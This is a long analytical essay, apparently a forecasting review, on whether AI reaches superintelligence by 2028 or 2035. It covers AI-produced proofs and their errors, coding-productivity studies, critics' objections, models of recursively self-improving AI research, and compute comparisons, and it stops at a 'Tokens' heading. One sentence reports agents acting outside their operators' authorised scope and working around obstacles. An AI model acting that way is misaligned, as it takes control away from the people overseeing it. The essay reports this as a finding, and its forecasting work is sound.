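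On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model. They form 372 families of related results and came from an evaluation in which OpenAI gave the model roughly 4,000 problems. Most came from one fixed procedure that used about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*.

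One of the exceptions to that procedure is a manuscript on the Riemann hypothesis, which a human edited to make it readable. The hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics, is that all the interesting zeros of a certain function have real part exactly 1/2. The manuscript rules out zeros with real part above 7/8, which is much weaker but still far beyond what mathematicians had managed. Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out* quotes a post by Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University: "If a human did this, it would be an instant Fields Medal".

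Within a day OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two relied on, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). OpenAI also revised 14 others. About 42% of the main results came with a proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the manuscripts to be correct or fixable but some to contain errors that may be serious, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). He worries mainly about the manuscripts without Lean proofs, which are the majority.

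A computer can confirm that a Lean proof proves the statement written in code, but a person still has to check that this statement matches the one in the paper. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026) examines OpenAI's best-known result, its September proof that a moving fluid can develop a singularity in finite time. In places the Lean code assumes more than OpenAI's paper does and therefore proves less, so it doesn't verify the written proof. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Anders Hansen of Cambridge, who led the study, nevertheless thinks the code contains a valid solution, different from the one in OpenAI's paper.

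Mistakes seem to be common but usually repairable. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes a checking system, OSVerify, that found a nontrivial mistake in each of eleven OpenAI preprints. Experts confirmed the mistakes, and the main conclusions survived revision. Human papers contain repairable mistakes too, so these are only weak evidence against the model's mathematical ability. However, OpenAI's internal review had missed all eleven, which is stronger evidence against the model's autonomy.

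The results of late October and November are harder to judge because they are so new. On 26 October OpenAI announced a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), a widely used assumption about how fast any algorithm can solve certain problems. The title of one November paper, *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (2026), suggests that some computer scientists have already accepted the disproof. Another paper has the more careful title *Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation* (2026). OpenAI also announced a proof about Yang–Mills theory, which underpins particle physics, but outsiders can't give it much weight yet because OpenAI has kept the 1,147 pages private while a committee of five physicists decides what to do with them.

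Checking has gone further for Valiant's conjecture, a 1979 claim that some easily defined polynomials cannot be computed efficiently. Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic published independent proofs on 23 November, both with Lean code, and that three separately written checking programs have accepted Anthropic's proof. No thorough review by human mathematicians is public yet.

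If most of this holds up, AI is already better than the best humans at proving or refuting precise statements, which is one important part of mathematics. It is still worse at explaining the results. *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (Information Age, 2026) describes a mathematician's senior colleague who found one of his favourite problems among those solved but couldn't make sense of the paper that solved it.

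The systems may also be poor at noticing what matters. In a long OpenAI preprint about multiplying matrices, computer scientists Or Zamir and Ryan Williams spotted an intermediate step that would settle how large a circuit must be to detect duplicates in a list, a question open since the early 1970s. A human expert who had proved this would have presented it as a main result, but Fakti's *OpenAI model solves 50-year-old computer science problem* reports that OpenAI had not presented it as a discovery. The article also reports that nobody has confirmed it.

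### How much of the work is autonomous

Even if each of the 372 families answers a separate problem, the model succeeded on only about 9% of the 4,000 it received. OpenAI then chose which results were significant enough to publish. In a more controlled test, Epoch's FrontierMath Erdős set, AI solved 2 of 68 open problems (3%) within a fixed budget. The two rates aren't directly comparable, because the problems and budgets differed. Both are impressive for problems that people had failed to solve, but a mathematician who leaves AI to work on such a problem alone should usually expect it to fail.

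More computing can raise the odds of success. TNW reported that OpenAI ran about 10,000 agents for 88 hours on the fluid proof. That is about a century of work for one agent. How much human thought went into the proof is disputed. Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, two mathematicians who had been working on the problem, alleged that OpenAI had accessed their data and used their ideas, which OpenAI denies.

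A low success rate matters much less if a machine can pick out the successes. Lean does this in mathematics, at least for results that the model can formalise. Where there is no formal proof, AI reviewers have been unreliable. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* describes a proof that GPT-6 Pro drafted and OpenAI's agent Codex reviewed, in which the checking tool OSVerify then found a major error. After GPT-6 Pro fixed it, ChatGPT and Codex checked the new version three more times without finding a problem. OSVerify then found a second error, which invalidated the proof. This account comes from OSVerify's developers, who are reporting on their own tool. But OSVerify also runs on frontier models, so the example suggests that better-organised AI checking could replace some human checking.

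In other cases the human contribution is already small. In *The Hyperclique Hypothesis is False*, Fischer (2026) credits a new theorem in computer science almost entirely to AI. It came out of a long chat with Astra, and Claude Opus 5.5 then refined it, both with minimal input from him. He still takes full responsibility for the paper, so a human had to decide that the argument was good enough to sign.

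A larger example comes from software. Jarred Sumner used AI agents to rewrite Bun, the program he created to run JavaScript code, from the programming language Zig into Rust. The agents ported 535,496 lines in 11 days with one engineer supervising. That is about 49,000 lines a day, or 1.7 lines a second over an eight-hour day, so the engineer can't have read most of the code closely. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), lists the port among the feats that almost anyone might eventually be able to buy for a few dollars.

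This was a big job done with real autonomy, but porting a program suits AI unusually well. The old version shows exactly what the new one should do, and automatic tests reveal where the two differ. The account also comes from inside a company that sells coding agents, because Anthropic has owned Bun since December 2025.

AI research rarely has such a clear target. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind two unpublished papers, whose answers the model could not have seen in training. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Two cases is a very small sample, and Opus 4.8 is older than Astra. Still, the outcome fits METR's finding that its researchers had no use for the evaluations AI systems designed.

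Agents have also acted outside the scope their operators authorised, sometimes working around obstacles to do so. This shows that they can pursue a goal persistently, as an autonomous worker must, but also that they are unreliable and still need human supervision.

### More code, but not much more software

Productivity studies give a broader picture than individual feats. In July 2026, He and colleagues found that pull requests, the changes that programmers propose to a shared codebase, were at 2.09 times their baseline. In September, Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but releases of finished software by only 30%, and that downloads did not rise to match.

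One explanation is that coding is only part of the work. If coding takes up a share s of the effort behind a release, and AI makes that share 2.8 times faster, the rate of releases goes up by a factor of

1 / (1 − s + s/2.8).

This equals 1.3 when s is about 0.36. Coding would then be a little over a third of the job, and even infinitely fast coding would raise releases by only 56%. The calculation is crude, since it uses 180%, the top of the range. If AI typically doubled the speed of coding instead, coding would be 46% of the job and releases could rise by at most 86%. Some of the additional code may also be of little use, in which case AI has sped up useful coding by less than the measured rise in activity.

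These studies are good evidence that today's systems don't yet decide what to build, review code or find out what users want well enough to make much difference. They aren't direct evidence against the 2028 forecast, because AI that met the forecast would also do these slow parts of the job, and do them faster. They also give a reason not to use the amount of AI output to measure how close the forecast is to being met.

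### Do language models lack something necessary?

Some critics think that more computing power and training won't close the gap, because language models lack an ability that general autonomy requires. Yann LeCun, Gary Marcus and Andrej Karpathy have made the best-known arguments of this kind, though they disagree about which ability is missing.

LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks and formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, thinks it is a world model, an internal simulation that an animal or machine can use to predict the effects of its actions. He proposed a design for one in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022). He thinks machines would have to learn a world model largely from video and other sensory data, because text carries too little information about the world.

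He has also argued that language models are bound to fail at long tasks. If each token has a chance e of taking the answer irrecoverably off course, an answer of n tokens is right with probability

(1 − e)^n.

If each token has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of an error that makes the whole answer wrong, a 1,000-token answer is right 37% of the time and a 10,000-token answer is almost never right.

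The 2026 results have weakened both arguments. ARC Prize found that Astra turned unfamiliar games into compact symbolic models, which it used to track the state of the game and plan its moves. Models also produce long proofs that pass a Lean check, which they could hardly do if their mistakes were irrecoverable. The formula leaves out a system's ability to notice an error and go back, which is easy when it has a proof checker or a set of tests.

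Proofs and grid games are weaker evidence against LeCun's claim about the physical world, because neither requires much understanding of how objects behave. In September 2026 he still said that language models would not lead to human-level intelligence. He may be right that they will never do physical work such as running a kitchen, but the 2028 forecast concerns cognitive work, so it could come true anyway.

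Marcus has argued for many years that neural networks generalise badly beyond their training data because they lack symbolic machinery, such as explicit rules and variables. He regards their tendency to make things up as a symptom of this. A strong version of his view is hard to reconcile with AI systems' success on open problems and unfamiliar games, where they can't succeed by recalling the answer. Marcus can fairly reply that the best systems now rely on symbolic tools such as Lean. When ARC Prize gave Astra a place to run code, Astra wrote its own maze solvers and planners. A proponent of the forecast can agree, because if a language model can build whatever symbolic tools it needs, their absence from the network itself needn't delay progress.

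AI systems are still unreliable in the way Marcus complains about. The Information Age article reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, when asked about one of OpenAI's high-profile results, called it "a serious hallucination". Either the result or the model's assessment of it was badly wrong, and a person would have to find out which.

Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founding researchers, told Patel in October 2025 that it would take about a decade to make agents work properly. He also said coding agents had been little help on an unusual project of his. But by January 2026 he was leaving about 80% of his coding to agents.

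His more lasting objection is that language models lack continual learning, the ability to remember something after hearing it once and build on it. Training sets a model's internal numbers, which then stay fixed while people use it. After a month of work at a company, an agent would remember only what it had written down and what still fit into the text it could read at one time. Scores on ARC-AGI-3 give a rough idea of how much this limits performance. At the maximum setting, Astra scored more than a third lower when it had to rely on its own notes.

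Proponents can cite the same experiment, because ordinary engineering recovered nearly all of the lost score. Companies can also retrain their models every few months on what the agents have learned. Patel wrote in 2025 that the lack of continual learning was a major reason to expect slower progress, yet he now expects superintelligence by 2030. But ARC Prize's human players got through about nine games in 90 minutes, so each game covers roughly ten minutes of a person's experience. The test can't show whether notes and summaries would work as well in a job that takes people years to learn.

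Another reply is that AI systems doing research could discover whatever is missing, even if current methods never produce it on their own. Progress would then depend on whether systems that still lack this ability can do good enough research to discover it. The agents Kirgis and colleagues tested could run the experiments but didn't produce a result the original researchers would accept.

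## Whether automated AI research would speed itself up

An automated coder would still be some way from superintelligence. It could write any program a company's researchers asked for, but people would still decide which experiments to run and work out what the results meant. Forecasters who expect superintelligence within a year or so of the automated coder think AI will soon take over those jobs too, and that AI research will then go so fast that it reaches superintelligence in months.

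People who make this argument sometimes mean that automation would speed up research once, perhaps tenfold, and sometimes that research would keep accelerating because each new AI would be a better researcher than the one that designed it. Continuing acceleration is the bolder claim, and it depends on a condition that researchers can try to measure.

### From Good's argument to a dated forecast

Good wrote that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow once a machine could design better machines. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) explains that it might not, because each improvement may be harder to find than the one before. If every new machine is twice as good at research, but each improvement takes three times as much research as the last, progress slows down.

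Aschenbrenner's forecast that progress would speed up tenfold already allowed for steep losses of this kind. That speedup would still produce a decade of progress in a year, so his argument depends only on the one-off gain.

Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025), in *Takeoff Forecast*, worked out a timetable for *AI 2027*. They assumed that a superhuman coder arrives in March 2027, as in the story, and that the company gets no more computing power for training afterwards. For each later step, they estimated how many years human researchers would need without AI's help, then divided by the speed-up from AI, which grows along the way.

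| Milestone | Median date (80% interval) | Speed-up of software research | Years humans alone would need to reach the next milestone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | March 2027 (assumed) | 5 times | about 4, with a 15% chance of none |
| Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) | July 2027 (March 2027 to March 2028) | 25 times | 19 (2.3 to 380) |
| Superintelligent AI researcher, vastly better than the best human one | November 2027 (May 2027 to 2034) | 250 times | 95 (2.4 to 1,000,000) |
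| Superintelligence | April 2028 (June 2027 to after 2100) | 2,000 times | |

In the third row, for example, humans would have needed 19 years to reach the milestone from a SAR. AI speeds up the work 25 times at the start of that step and 250 times at the end, so the step takes about four months.

Even in this forecast, the median date for superintelligence falls after the 2028 deadline. At the median pace, superintelligence arrives 13 months after a superhuman coder, so meeting the deadline would require the coder to arrive by about December 2026. The 2028 forecast requires only that AI be better than the best humans, whereas Kokotajlo and Lifland define superintelligence as leading the best professional in every field by twice as much as that professional leads the median one. On their path, AI could meet the somewhat lower standard a few months earlier.

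The intervals are enormous, and it is easy to see why. Kokotajlo and Lifland suppose that the field will have put in about ten years of research, at the 2025 pace, by the time AI matches the median researcher at a leading company. Another x years would take it to the level of the best researcher. They treat the step from there to a superintelligent researcher as twice as long, measured in doublings of total research. The number of years it takes is then

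(10 + x) × ((10 + x)/10)² − (10 + x).

The estimate is 19 years if x is 5, the central guess, but 2.3 years if x is 1 and 394 years if x is 25. So nearly all the uncertainty about this step comes from one guess about how far the best researchers are above the median. Kokotajlo and Lifland later added a warning that the forecast "relies substantially on intuitive judgment".

### Where the assumed speed-ups come from

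Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate that a superhuman coder would make the coding in AI research about 100 times faster, but research as a whole only five times faster. The rest of the work, such as waiting for experiments to finish, would limit the overall speedup, an effect that computer engineers call Amdahl's law. If nothing else about research changed, coding would have to be 81% of the work for both estimates to hold. The studies of software releases implied a share of only a third to a half.

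Kokotajlo and Lifland get to five by supposing that companies would also do research differently:

- A company could give most of its chips to its best project for a while, because the next experiment would always be ready to run (1.5 to 3 times faster).
- Researchers would look for smaller experiments that answer the same question (1.2 to 2 times).
- AI would catch bugs before an experiment wasted chip time, and stop failed runs early (1.2 to 2 times).
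- Experiments could test more things at once (1.1 to 1.5 times).

They multiply these gains together, reduce the result because copies of one AI share the same blind spots, and round down. Multiplying assumes the gains are independent, which seems doubtful, since a company that already runs small experiments has less waste to cut. When Kokotajlo and Lifland extended the method to a SAR, they got a 417-fold speed-up, which they rejected as too high.

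They took their figure of 25 for a SAR from surveys instead. AI safety researchers estimated how much slower their work would go with a tenth of their chips. Eight current or former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind estimated how much faster research would go if everyone were as good as the best, and their median answer was 6.25 times. Surveys are probably better than multiplying guesses, but eight people can't settle a number on which the whole timetable depends. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full coding automation three to five years later, in large part because of smaller assumed speed-ups.

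In *Couldn't the Amdahl's Law argument work in the opposite direction*, a forum discussion of the forecast, one participant replies that each milestone already accounts for the AI's weakest skill. A superhuman AI researcher (SAR) must match the best researchers at every part of the job, including any part that would otherwise hold up the rest. This is a good answer where the slow part is thinking, but not where researchers are waiting for a computer.

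### The condition for acceleration

Economists use a simple model to ask whether research that feeds back on itself speeds up. Let A be software efficiency and L the amount of research effort. The model, which goes back to the economist Charles Jones, is

growth rate of A = c × L^λ × A^(−β)

where c is a constant. The exponent λ measures how well research divides among many workers. If it is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast, and if it is lower, some of their work is duplicated or has to wait for other work. The exponent β measures how much harder improvements become to find as software gets better.

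While humans do the research, L grows only as fast as companies can hire. Once AI does it, better software increases L directly. A company that doubles the efficiency of its software can run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. If L rises in proportion to A, the growth rate becomes

c × A^(λ − β).

Software progress accelerates if the returns parameter r, which is λ/β, is above 1, and slows down if r is below 1. Each doubling of software efficiency takes 2^(β − λ) times as long as the one before. If β is 1, each doubling takes 87% as long as the last when r is 1.2, and 123% as long when r is 0.7.

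If r stayed at 1.2, infinitely many doublings would fit into less than eight times the length of the first one. This can't happen, because there must be a limit to what a given set of chips can do, and r has to fall as software gets near that limit. But if the limit is far away, software could improve enormously first.

The value of r has a limited effect over a short period. Three doublings take 2.6 times as long as the first one if r is 1.2, and 3.7 times as long if r is 0.7. *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) gives an example in which the first doubling takes a month, r is 0.7 and λ is 1, so each doubling takes 35% longer than the last instead of 23%. The next four doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, and software still improves about 30-fold in under a year. Eth and Davidson think this is roughly as fast as AI improves today with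 the help of new chips. For the 2028 forecast, the size of the initial speed-up is probably more important than whether r is above 1, because so little time is left.

### Estimates of r

Where research has followed a steady trend, r is the growth rate of software efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Researchers can therefore estimate it from the past, before AI automates anything. Eth and Davidson collected these central estimates, all but the last of them from Epoch AI:

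| Field | r |
|---|---|
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Reinforcement learning (amount of data needed) | 1.6 |
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 |
| Solvers for logic problems | 3.5 |
| Algorithms in general | about 4 |

Image recognition is the most relevant field, because it uses the same kind of neural networks as language models. Epoch measured research effort in the field by counting the people who published papers, and its 90% interval runs from 0.8 to 2.4. The figure of 4 is much less reliable. Eth and Davidson got it by dividing a typical algorithm's yearly improvement on large problems (28%) by the yearly growth in programming jobs and degrees (7%). They advise readers to take the result with "an especially large grain of salt".

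Their own best guess for r in AI software is roughly 1 to 4. They raise the historical figures because companies also improve a model after training it, which may double r, and because better software can make AI more capable as well as cheaper to run, which may double it again. Both reasons are sensible, but nobody has measured either effect. Without these adjustments, the most relevant estimate is 1.4, and its interval includes values well below 1.

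Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, are more cautious. They lower r to account for experiments that need chips, and end up with a range of 0.4 to 3.6 and a median of 1.2. They then simulate what happens after a company replaces every human researcher with 30 equally good AIs, each thinking 30 times as fast. Software progress speeds up at once by 2 to 32 times, with a median of 8, and software can improve by between 6 and 16 factors of ten before reaching its limit. The simulations give these probabilities:

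| Amount of AI progress, at recent rates | Within one year | Within four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years' worth | about 60% | about 40% |
| At least 10 years' worth | about 20% | about 10% |

AI went from GPT-2 to the first ChatGPT in about three years, and from there to OpenAI's o3 in another three. Davidson and Houlden expect the starting point to be AI that already does research as well as people, so a similar advance would probably make it clearly superhuman in many fields. They call the model "a back-of-the-envelope calculation". They chose a range of 0.4 to 3.6 for r, spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, which puts 58% of the probability above 1. The model's chance of acceleration follows almost directly from that choice.

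Their simulation tends to produce a slower takeoff than *AI 2027*. By a rough comparison, they give about a 20% chance to a takeoff faster than Kokotajlo and Lifland's median. All these probabilities also assume that AI research is fully automated and that nobody stops to check whether the new systems are safe. To get the chance of superintelligence by a given date, a forecaster has to multiply these probabilities by the chance that research is automated early enough.

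### Experiments need chips

An AI company can copy its automated researchers but not its chips, which the researchers have to share to test their ideas. These tests take a lot of computing power. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90% of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to experiments and other work outside its final training runs.

Davidson and Houlden include this constraint by writing research input as

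L^α × C^(1 − α)

where C is the computing power for experiments and α is the weight of labour. If α is 0.5 and C stays fixed, a million times more labour gives a thousand times more research input. In this formula, more labour always helps. Its critics think the true relation may be more like that between drivers and lorries, where hiring a second driver for every lorry adds a little and hiring a tenth adds nothing. If so, the feedback would stop once every chip was running a well-chosen experiment, whatever the value of r had been before.

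In 2025, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu used changes in the relative price of researchers and chips to try to find out which view is right. Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, describe the findings as inconclusive.

Eth and Davidson reply that better software also reduces the computing power each experiment needs, so a fixed set of chips can run more experiments every year. Small experiments can replace large ones. For example, OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power. If chips became scarce while researchers were plentiful, the field could move towards methods that need more thought and fewer experiments.

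Eth and Davidson acknowledge a weakness in this reply. If the best models keep getting larger, small experiments may become less informative about them. Cunningham and colleagues discuss some evidence for this from Hans Gundlach and others, who found that algorithmic progress made training about 2.5 times more efficient each year at the largest scale but only 1.5 times at small scale. An improvement that helps only in huge training runs is of little use to a company whose computing power has stopped growing.

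Still, researchers may have found large-scale improvements because they were expecting larger computers. With a fixed supply of chips, they would have had good reason to look for other kinds of improvement. Past data can't show how well that would work, because the leading companies' supply of chips has kept growing.

The supply of chips would probably also grow during a takeoff, since more capable AI earns money that can buy more of them. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) model this wider feedback loop in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* In a simple simulation, fully automating software research and automating 5% of the work in other sectors leads to explosive growth within six years. That would be much too slow to make the 2028 forecast come true, but it could matter for the 2035 forecast, even if software progress alone can't keep accelerating.

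### Dividing the work among millions

A million researchers may not make progress a million times faster than one, because some of the work may have to be done in sequence. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) cites a July 2026 report for Epoch AI by the economist Phil Trammell, who argues in the title that even after R&D is automated, "parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity".

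The model above shows why "delay" could be the right word. Each doubling takes 2^(λ(1/r − 1)) times as long as the last. Suppose r is 1.2 and the first doubling takes a month. If work divides perfectly, so that λ is 1, infinitely many doublings fit into about nine months. If λ is 0.2 instead, they take more than three and a half years. Progress accelerates in both cases, but the lower λ moves the end of a takeoff that would have fitted into 2027 to the 2030s or close to them.

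Estimates of r from past data already include some of this loss, because human researchers get in each other's way too. The loss could be worse among millions of AIs than among thousands of people, but Eth and Davidson expect the opposite, since copies of an AI can share knowledge much more easily than people can. A company can also use its chips to run fewer AIs faster, which helps when one task has to wait for another. However, copies of the same system tend to have the same ideas and miss the same mistakes. Kokotajlo and Lifland guess that this alone could cut a SAR's speed-up by between 5% and about 70%.

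Training a new generation of AI can also take months, however quickly its designers think. Eth and Davidson answer that developers can use gains in training efficiency to shorten the runs. Davidson and Houlden tested a version of their model in which some of the software gains go toward shorter training runs, and their main conclusion held.

### Diminishing returns and spurts

One of the philosopher David Thorstad's central objections to the intelligence explosion is that research has diminishing returns, because good ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Economists have found this in industries from farming to semiconductors, where steady progress has taken more and more researchers. Proponents of a fast takeoff accept this and include it in their model as β. They disagree with Thorstad about whether AI would add researchers quickly enough to make up for it.

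The model uses the same β for every kind of improvement, but AI may be good at finding only the easy ones. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an agent to an orchard robot that quickly picks the low apples and leaves the rest. Fast early progress would then be weak evidence about later progress.

METR tested this on the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, contestants had made training 33 times faster in 82 steps, and each further 1% improvement took a person about 16 hours, or roughly $2,500 of work. METR gave six AI models the already highly optimised program from March 2026 and let each spend up to $10,000 on computing, but they made only small contributions. This is a hard test, because people had already found nearly all the easy improvements.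 A company's own programs, which change all the time, probably have more of them left.

Cunningham and colleagues also describe how progress could come in a spurt. If training has two parts that cost the same and AI can improve only one, making that part free would halve the cost of training, and progress would then stop until somebody improved the other part. Some parts also have little room for improvement. If a program uses a chip at 50% of its maximum speed, research can at most double the program's speed on that chip.

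More importantly for the 2028 forecast, AI might get very good at research that a computer can check, such as making training cheaper, without getting much better at work that needs judgement. AI research could then speed itself up while AI remained mediocre at law or management. That would fit the results from 2026, when AI systems proved difficult theorems but designed evaluations that METR's researchers couldn't use. This limitation might not last, because a narrow system could, for example, discover a way for models to learn from experience as people do.

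### What companies measured in 2026

Eth and Davidson assume that research effort rises in proportion to software efficiency, which is reasonable when AI does all the research. People still do much of it today, so Cunningham and colleagues tried to measure how much a better AI adds to research now. They estimate r at about 1, because software efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. By these estimates, acceleration sustains itself only if each extra point on the index makes research at least 15% more productive.

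Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI's benefit to engineers was still doubtful. Anthropic's staff later said that Claude made them about four times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues think this estimate is very likely too high, but even if it were accurate, productivity would have risen by only 9% per point. It would have had to rise about tenfold over those 16 points to reach the threshold. They conclude that the feedback is "not currently strong enough", though it seems to be strengthening.

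The conclusion depends heavily on r. If r were 1.7, well within Davidson and Houlden's range, the threshold would fall to 9% and Anthropic would already have met it. In a note about the paper published by METR (2026), two of its authors, Whitfill and Tom Cunningham, warn that the calibration is "very loose" and that they can't rule out a rapid and extended acceleration.

Earlier work on trading capability against computing power implies that one extra point on the index has about the same effect as running 15% to 30% more AI researchers. If that is right and r is 1, their model implies that a company would reach the threshold only when at least half of its research budget went on running AI researchers. No company publishes that share, but it is rising fast. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research computing used for internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. An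 OpenAI chart reproduced by Willison (2026) shows the median researcher's spending on agents rising from almost nothing in February to about $600 a day in late August.

The evidence that AI research is going faster is mixed, and more spending doesn't prove that it is. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* compares research decisions made by people and by Claude. Cunningham and colleagues report that in this comparison Claude Mythos Preview did better than the humans 64% of the time, up from 50% for 2025 models. In September Anthropic estimated that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, but this was the company's own rating, and it had found no sustained doubling of its rate of progress.

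OpenAI announced the same month that it had built an automated research intern that could do well-defined research tasks that take a person a few days. People still had to step in during more than half of the four- to eight-hour tasks that its agents completed. This fits the slow growth that Naam found in OpenAI's real-work horizon. Agents that need help this often save their supervisors some time, but a company would need a great many supervisors to run a million of them.

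METR's November study of Anthropic is the best evidence that things have since changed. If the pace of progress has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI has sped progress up about 1.8 times, a large one-off gain. Whether this also begins a continuing acceleration depends on how recently the gain came. Spread over the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.8, it is less than 4% per point, far below Cunningham and colleagues' threshold. If nearly all of it had come with the latest four points, it would be about 16% per point, just above the threshold.

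## Putting AI work and human thought in the same unit

Faster research could make AI more capable and also let each chip run more copies of it. To judge the 2035 forecast, though, a forecaster has to decide how much thinking a running copy does compared with a person. People have tried this by counting arithmetic, tokens or completed tasks. In the first half of 2026, all the world's AI compared with all the world's people roughly like this:

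| Unit | AI | People | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic, with every AI chip at full speed | 2 × 10^22 FLOP/s | 8 × 10^24 FLOP/s | 1 to 400 |
| Tokens read and written | 440 trillion a day | 4,000 trillion a day | 1 to 9 |
| Tokens written | about 50 trillion a day | 4,000 trillion a day | 1 to 80 |
| Completed tasks | 6 to 60 million workers | 3.6 billion workers | between 1 to 60 and 1 to 600 |

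Humanity leads in every row, by a factor of nine to several hundred. Reasonable changes to the assumptions widen that range much further.

### Arithmetic

The oldest method treats the brain as a computer and asks how powerful a machine would have to be to match it. Because AI chips differ, forecasters convert them into H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, or about 10^15 FLOP/s. The ratio of AI thinking to human thinking is then

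(C × 10^15) / (H × B)

where C is the world's stock of AI chips in H100-equivalents, H is the number of people, and B is the FLOP/s that would match one brain.

B is by far the least certain of these. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, consulted more than 30 experts and considered four ways of estimating it:

- The mechanistic method asks how much arithmetic it would take to model the brain's parts in enough detail to reproduce what the brain does.
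- The functional method starts from a part that software can already imitate to some extent, such as the retina or the visual cortex, and scales up to the whole brain.
- The limit method uses the brain's energy supply. By Landauer's principle, erasing a bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy, so the brain's energy budget puts a ceiling on its computing.
- The communication method starts from how much information the parts of the brain can pass to each other. Carlsmith discusses it only briefly and did not check the estimates.

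Carlsmith relies mostly on the mechanistic method, which suggests that 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s is enough to match a brain. He thinks 10^15 is more likely than not to be enough, and gives less than a 10% chance that more than 10^21 is needed. A philosopher by training, he says that neuroscientists have no consensus on this and that the experts he interviewed may have leaned towards low numbers.

The number of chips is much better known. Epoch AI counted more than 15 million H100-equivalents in January 2026, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. By May the stock had reached around 20 million, according to *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (You, 2026). It is larger now, since Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom shipped another 2 million H100-equivalents of Google's TPU chips in the third quarter.

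Twenty million H100-equivalents can do 2 × 10^22 FLOP/s. At 10^15 FLOP/s each, the brains of 8.2 billion people do a total of 8.2 × 10^24 FLOP/s, which gives the ratio of about 1 to 400. But if a brain needs only 10^13 FLOP/s, the chips already have a quarter of humanity's capacity, and if it needs 10^17, the ratio is about 1 to 41,000. At the growth rate Emberson gives in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, about 3.3 times a year, chip capacity would take nearly eight years to grow by the factor of 10,000 that separates the low and high estimates.

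The ratio also depends on which operations are counted. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* defines an H100-equivalent by 8-bit operations, a less precise kind of arithmetic that companies often use for inference. An H100 can do about twice as many of these per second, which would make the ratio 1 to 200, but B is too uncertain for a factor of two to be important.

The 2035 forecast is about how much thinking AI actually does, and chips do much less computation than their maximum. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 OpenAI used about 44% of its computing power to run models and the rest for training and experiments. Its figures imply that each H100-equivalent running models did about 2.4 × 10^14 FLOP/s, a quarter of the nominal speed. If both figures held for all the world's chips, the ratio would fall to about 1 to 4,000.

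Many of the world's chips also run something other than a leading language model. According to Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20–30% of global AI computing power in 2025. Dean (2025) assumed in *Compute Forecast*, the supplement to *AI 2027* on computing power, that Google and Meta used most of their chips for other purposes, mainly recommendation algorithms. It is unclear whether recommending videos should count as thinking.

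Counting arithmetic also leaves out memory, which often limits how fast a model can run. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* uses an index that accounts for arithmetic, memory and communication between chips. By this index, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026, while its capacity for 8-bit arithmetic grew only 2.6 times. According to a Russian news report, *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), one of Nvidia's GB300 chips can do the agent work of eight older H200s, though its advantage in peak arithmetic is much smaller. The index predicts output by calculation, and in one test with a real model the GB300 produced only about half the predicted output.

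Carlsmith made a similar point about brains, citing a brain simulation by the researcher Eugene Izhikevich that would have needed 10,000 terabytes to store the strengths of all the connections. Izhikevich didn't have that much memory, so his program had to regenerate the simulated anatomy at every time step.

The unit's biggest omission is software. Japan's Fugaku supercomputer, which cost about $1 billion, could do 4 × 10^17 FLOP/s in 2020. At 10^15 FLOP/s per brain, that matched 400 people, but nobody had a program that would make it think like even one. The unit is useful for estimating what hardware might eventually do with the right software, but it is a poor measure of how much thinking AI does today.

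### Tokens

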